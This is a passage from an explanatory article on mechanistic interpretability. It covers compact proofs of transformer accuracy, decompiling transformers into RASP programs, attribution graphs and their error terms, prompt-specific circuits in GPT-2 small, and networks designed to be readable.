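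Yip and colleagues also found that some of the apparent clutter was useful. Their formula for the main algorithm explained only 86% of the variation in the scores, while the simpler formula above explained 98%. The difference came from a weak second wave in each hidden unit. For some pairs of numbers, the main algorithm barely separates right answers from wrong ones, and the second wave makes up for this.

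### Why small leftovers make short proofs hard

If researchers understand a network, they should be able to prove how accurate it is without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* with 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network's single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. A 42 therefore gets about 12 times as much attention as a 40.

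The network has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running it on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. Shorter proofs use the account of the network's algorithm to cover many inputs at once.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Covers all inputs by checking those with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
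| Uses the full account of the algorithm | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee gets weaker. Short proofs give weaker guarantees because of the small weights that the account leaves out. In the matrix that determines attention, the component that represents a number's size is about 620 times as large as the next one, but a proof still has to allow for the worst way in which the smaller components could combine.

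For example, say that 100 leftover weights each raise or lower a wrong answer's score by 0.1. If their signs are unrelated, they typically change the score by about 1, but if the signs all match, they change it by 10. When the right answer leads by 5, the network will almost never make a mistake, but a proof that uses only the sizes of the weights can't rule one out. Networks also multiply several matrices together, which multiplies the worst cases too. Doing the full calculation could show that the leftovers mostly cancel, but then the proof would be long again.

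Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. Similarly, Yip and colleagues' estimate of the integral was off by 3% to 5% in practice, but the best limits they could prove quickly were between 48% and 70%.

A failed proof can reveal that an explanation does not fit a network. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports on 100 networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. One method proved that about half of them were nearly 100% accurate, but it could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% for the rest. Many of the networks for which the proof failed turned out to depart from the researchers' explanation, which the researchers might otherwise have applied to all 100.

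According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), proof and verification methods of this kind still work only on small models.

### Programs recovered from small transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates whole transformers into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The paper proves that any transformer built like GPT-2 has an exact translation, as long as a linear operation can replace its layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations.

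The exact program is exponentially long because information can go through each step of a transformer or bypass it, and the program must track each route separately. A transformer with 24 steps would have 2²⁴ routes, or about 17 million. Huang and colleagues therefore remove parts that have little effect and replace learned matrices with simple operations, such as "the same token" or "one position earlier". They count the result as faithful if all its predictions match the network's on at least 90% of inputs.

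For small transformers trained on formal tasks, this often produced short, readable programs. For instance, one program finds the majority symbol by counting, and another tracks open brackets. The same network can therefore have an exact program that is far too long to read and a readable one that may differ from it on up to a tenth of inputs, which is close to the trade-off Smolensky described.

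The method worked only on networks that could handle longer inputs than those in training. Huang and colleagues think the other networks rely on more entangled mechanisms. But the assumption about layer normalisation tends to hold for the networks where the method worked, so the failures may be partly due to the method.

Some networks also seem to represent a pattern separately from its content, as Fodor and Pylyshyn thought any mind must. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a transformer that learned patterns such as ABA, in which the first and third items match. Three of its attention heads gave similar outputs for the same pattern, whichever tokens filled it. Because the outputs were not identical, a rule that treats them as one symbol could fail in some cases.

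### Attribution graphs and their error terms

For large models, researchers usually explain one answer at a time. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model gets from a single prompt to its next word. The method replaces the model's feedforward blocks with transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts a block's output from its input using a few active features, and the graph shows which features raised or lowered others. When a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph can show a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin.

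The replacement doesn't match the original exactly, so the graph includes error terms. If a block outputs 8 and the transcoder predicts 7.4, the error term is 0.6. Adding it makes the total right for this prompt by definition, but it can't be used to predict the error for the next prompt. In this respect, error terms resemble the "damping" box in Cartwright's laser example.

Friedman and colleagues point out that these graphs also took the attention pattern as given, without explaining how it arose. The Anthropic team extended the graphs to attention later in 2025.

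A graph for one prompt is more useful if its features still apply when someone rewords the prompt. Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested this in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* for the sparse autoencoders and transcoders of five families of language models. They listed the 20 most active features before and after rewording the prompt, then calculated the overlap by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. If the lists share 10 features, the overlap is 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33.

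Replacing one word with a dictionary synonym gave average overlaps between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and the type of replacement. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the averages fell to between 0.13 and 0.54. At an overlap of 0.13, fewer than five of the original 20 features remain.

Only part of this is due to the replacement. GPT-2's own next-word prediction changed after 21% of the single-word substitutions, and dictionary synonyms don't always mean the same thing in context. To separate the two causes, Ladner and Althoff calculated how far a replacement's output could be from the original's across a whole range of rewordings. The error was substantial throughout GPT-2 and grew in later layers.

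Retraining one autoencoder with these tests in mind reduced the largest possible error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to survive rewording. Each layer also had to be checked separately, because the method can't yet handle a whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guarantees for attention near a particular input, but these also get looser as the number of dimensions grows.

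An attribution graph is therefore exact for a single prompt, but only because it includes terms for its own errors. Without those terms, it is an approximation. A collection of these graphs only describes individual cases until someone shows what they have in common.

### One task, many circuits

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the cases have in common. Its method traces the original model, so it doesn't need a replacement model or the error terms that come with one. When an attention head attends strongly to a token, the method lists the contributions from earlier parts of the model that caused this. It removes the largest ones until the attention falls below a threshold, then traces the removed contributions back in the same way. The result is a circuit, a set of components and the signals between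 them.

Franco and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small names which of two people receives something. The right answer is the name that occurs only once, so a one-line rule can solve the task. GPT-2 small nevertheless used different circuits depending on the order of the names. If Jack and Kelly go to the garden and Jack gives away a basketball, the receiver is the second person named, and the circuit marks Kelly with a signal they label "second item in a parallel pair". If Justin and Daniel are at the house and Daniel gives away a snack, the receiver comes first, and the circuit relies on vaguer cues about repeated structure. The same attention head moves the name to the output in both cases, but it receives different signals.

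Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, was more sensitive to the wording of the sentence than to the order of the names. A rule that perfectly describes both models' answers would therefore not explain how each model reaches them.

The circuits in GPT-2 small contained 85 components and 154 connections on average. A language model wrote a short description of each signal, and the signal counted as interpretable if the description fitted texts where it was strong more often than random texts. By this fairly low standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. The method doesn't trace what caused the feedforward blocks to send their signals.

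Arithmetic in a large model can look even more like a list. Nikankin and colleagues reported in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that a language model's sums depend on many hidden units that each follow a simple heuristic, such as responding when one of the numbers lies in a certain range. For 27 + 64, one unit might favour answers between 85 and 95 and another might favour answers that end in 1. Neither unit could do the sum alone, but 91 is the only answer that fits both. They found that combinations of such heuristics explained most of the model's accuracy, and saw no single general procedure like the one people learn at school. Training can produce a compact algorithm, as it did in the network that adds modulo 113, but that network was trained only on that task.

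### Networks built to be described

Researchers can also change the network so that rules fit it better, as McMillan and colleagues did with RuleNet in 1991. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were smaller, and many of their units matched recognisable concepts. Making the weights sparser made the models less capable, though the trade-off was milder in larger models. The researchers found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

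*Weights to Code* (2026) goes further with a "Discrete Transformer" designed for conversion into code. The method describes an attention head by testing whether it always attends to the token a fixed number of positions back or selects tokens by their content.

These networks show that training can produce mechanisms people can read, but not that ordinary networks contain the same mechanisms. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) provides a direct comparison. The tasks are to choose the right closing quotation mark (single or double) and the right closing bracket (square or curly). Somani extracted circuits of three and six connections from a specially designed transformer with about 8,000 weights. An automatic solver proved that they follow the rule on all 128 inputs for each task.

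Somani then replaced attention in the small model with short programs and retrained it. The model soon performed well again, but it had learned to route information around the programs, so they no longer affected its answers. Correct behaviour therefore didn't show that the model was using the programs. It came to depend on them only after further training that penalised it for performing well without them.

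In a model the size of GPT-2 small, the circuits that Somani extracted for these tasks were often nearly exact but failed on new examples. Somani therefore built a circuit for quotation marks in which a program replaces the head's attention, and adjusted only the weights that carry the program's output. This circuit has three connections and provably follows the rule on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, though the solver found a counterexample outside that set. The bracket task requires the same procedure with different symbols, but its extracted circuit was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads.
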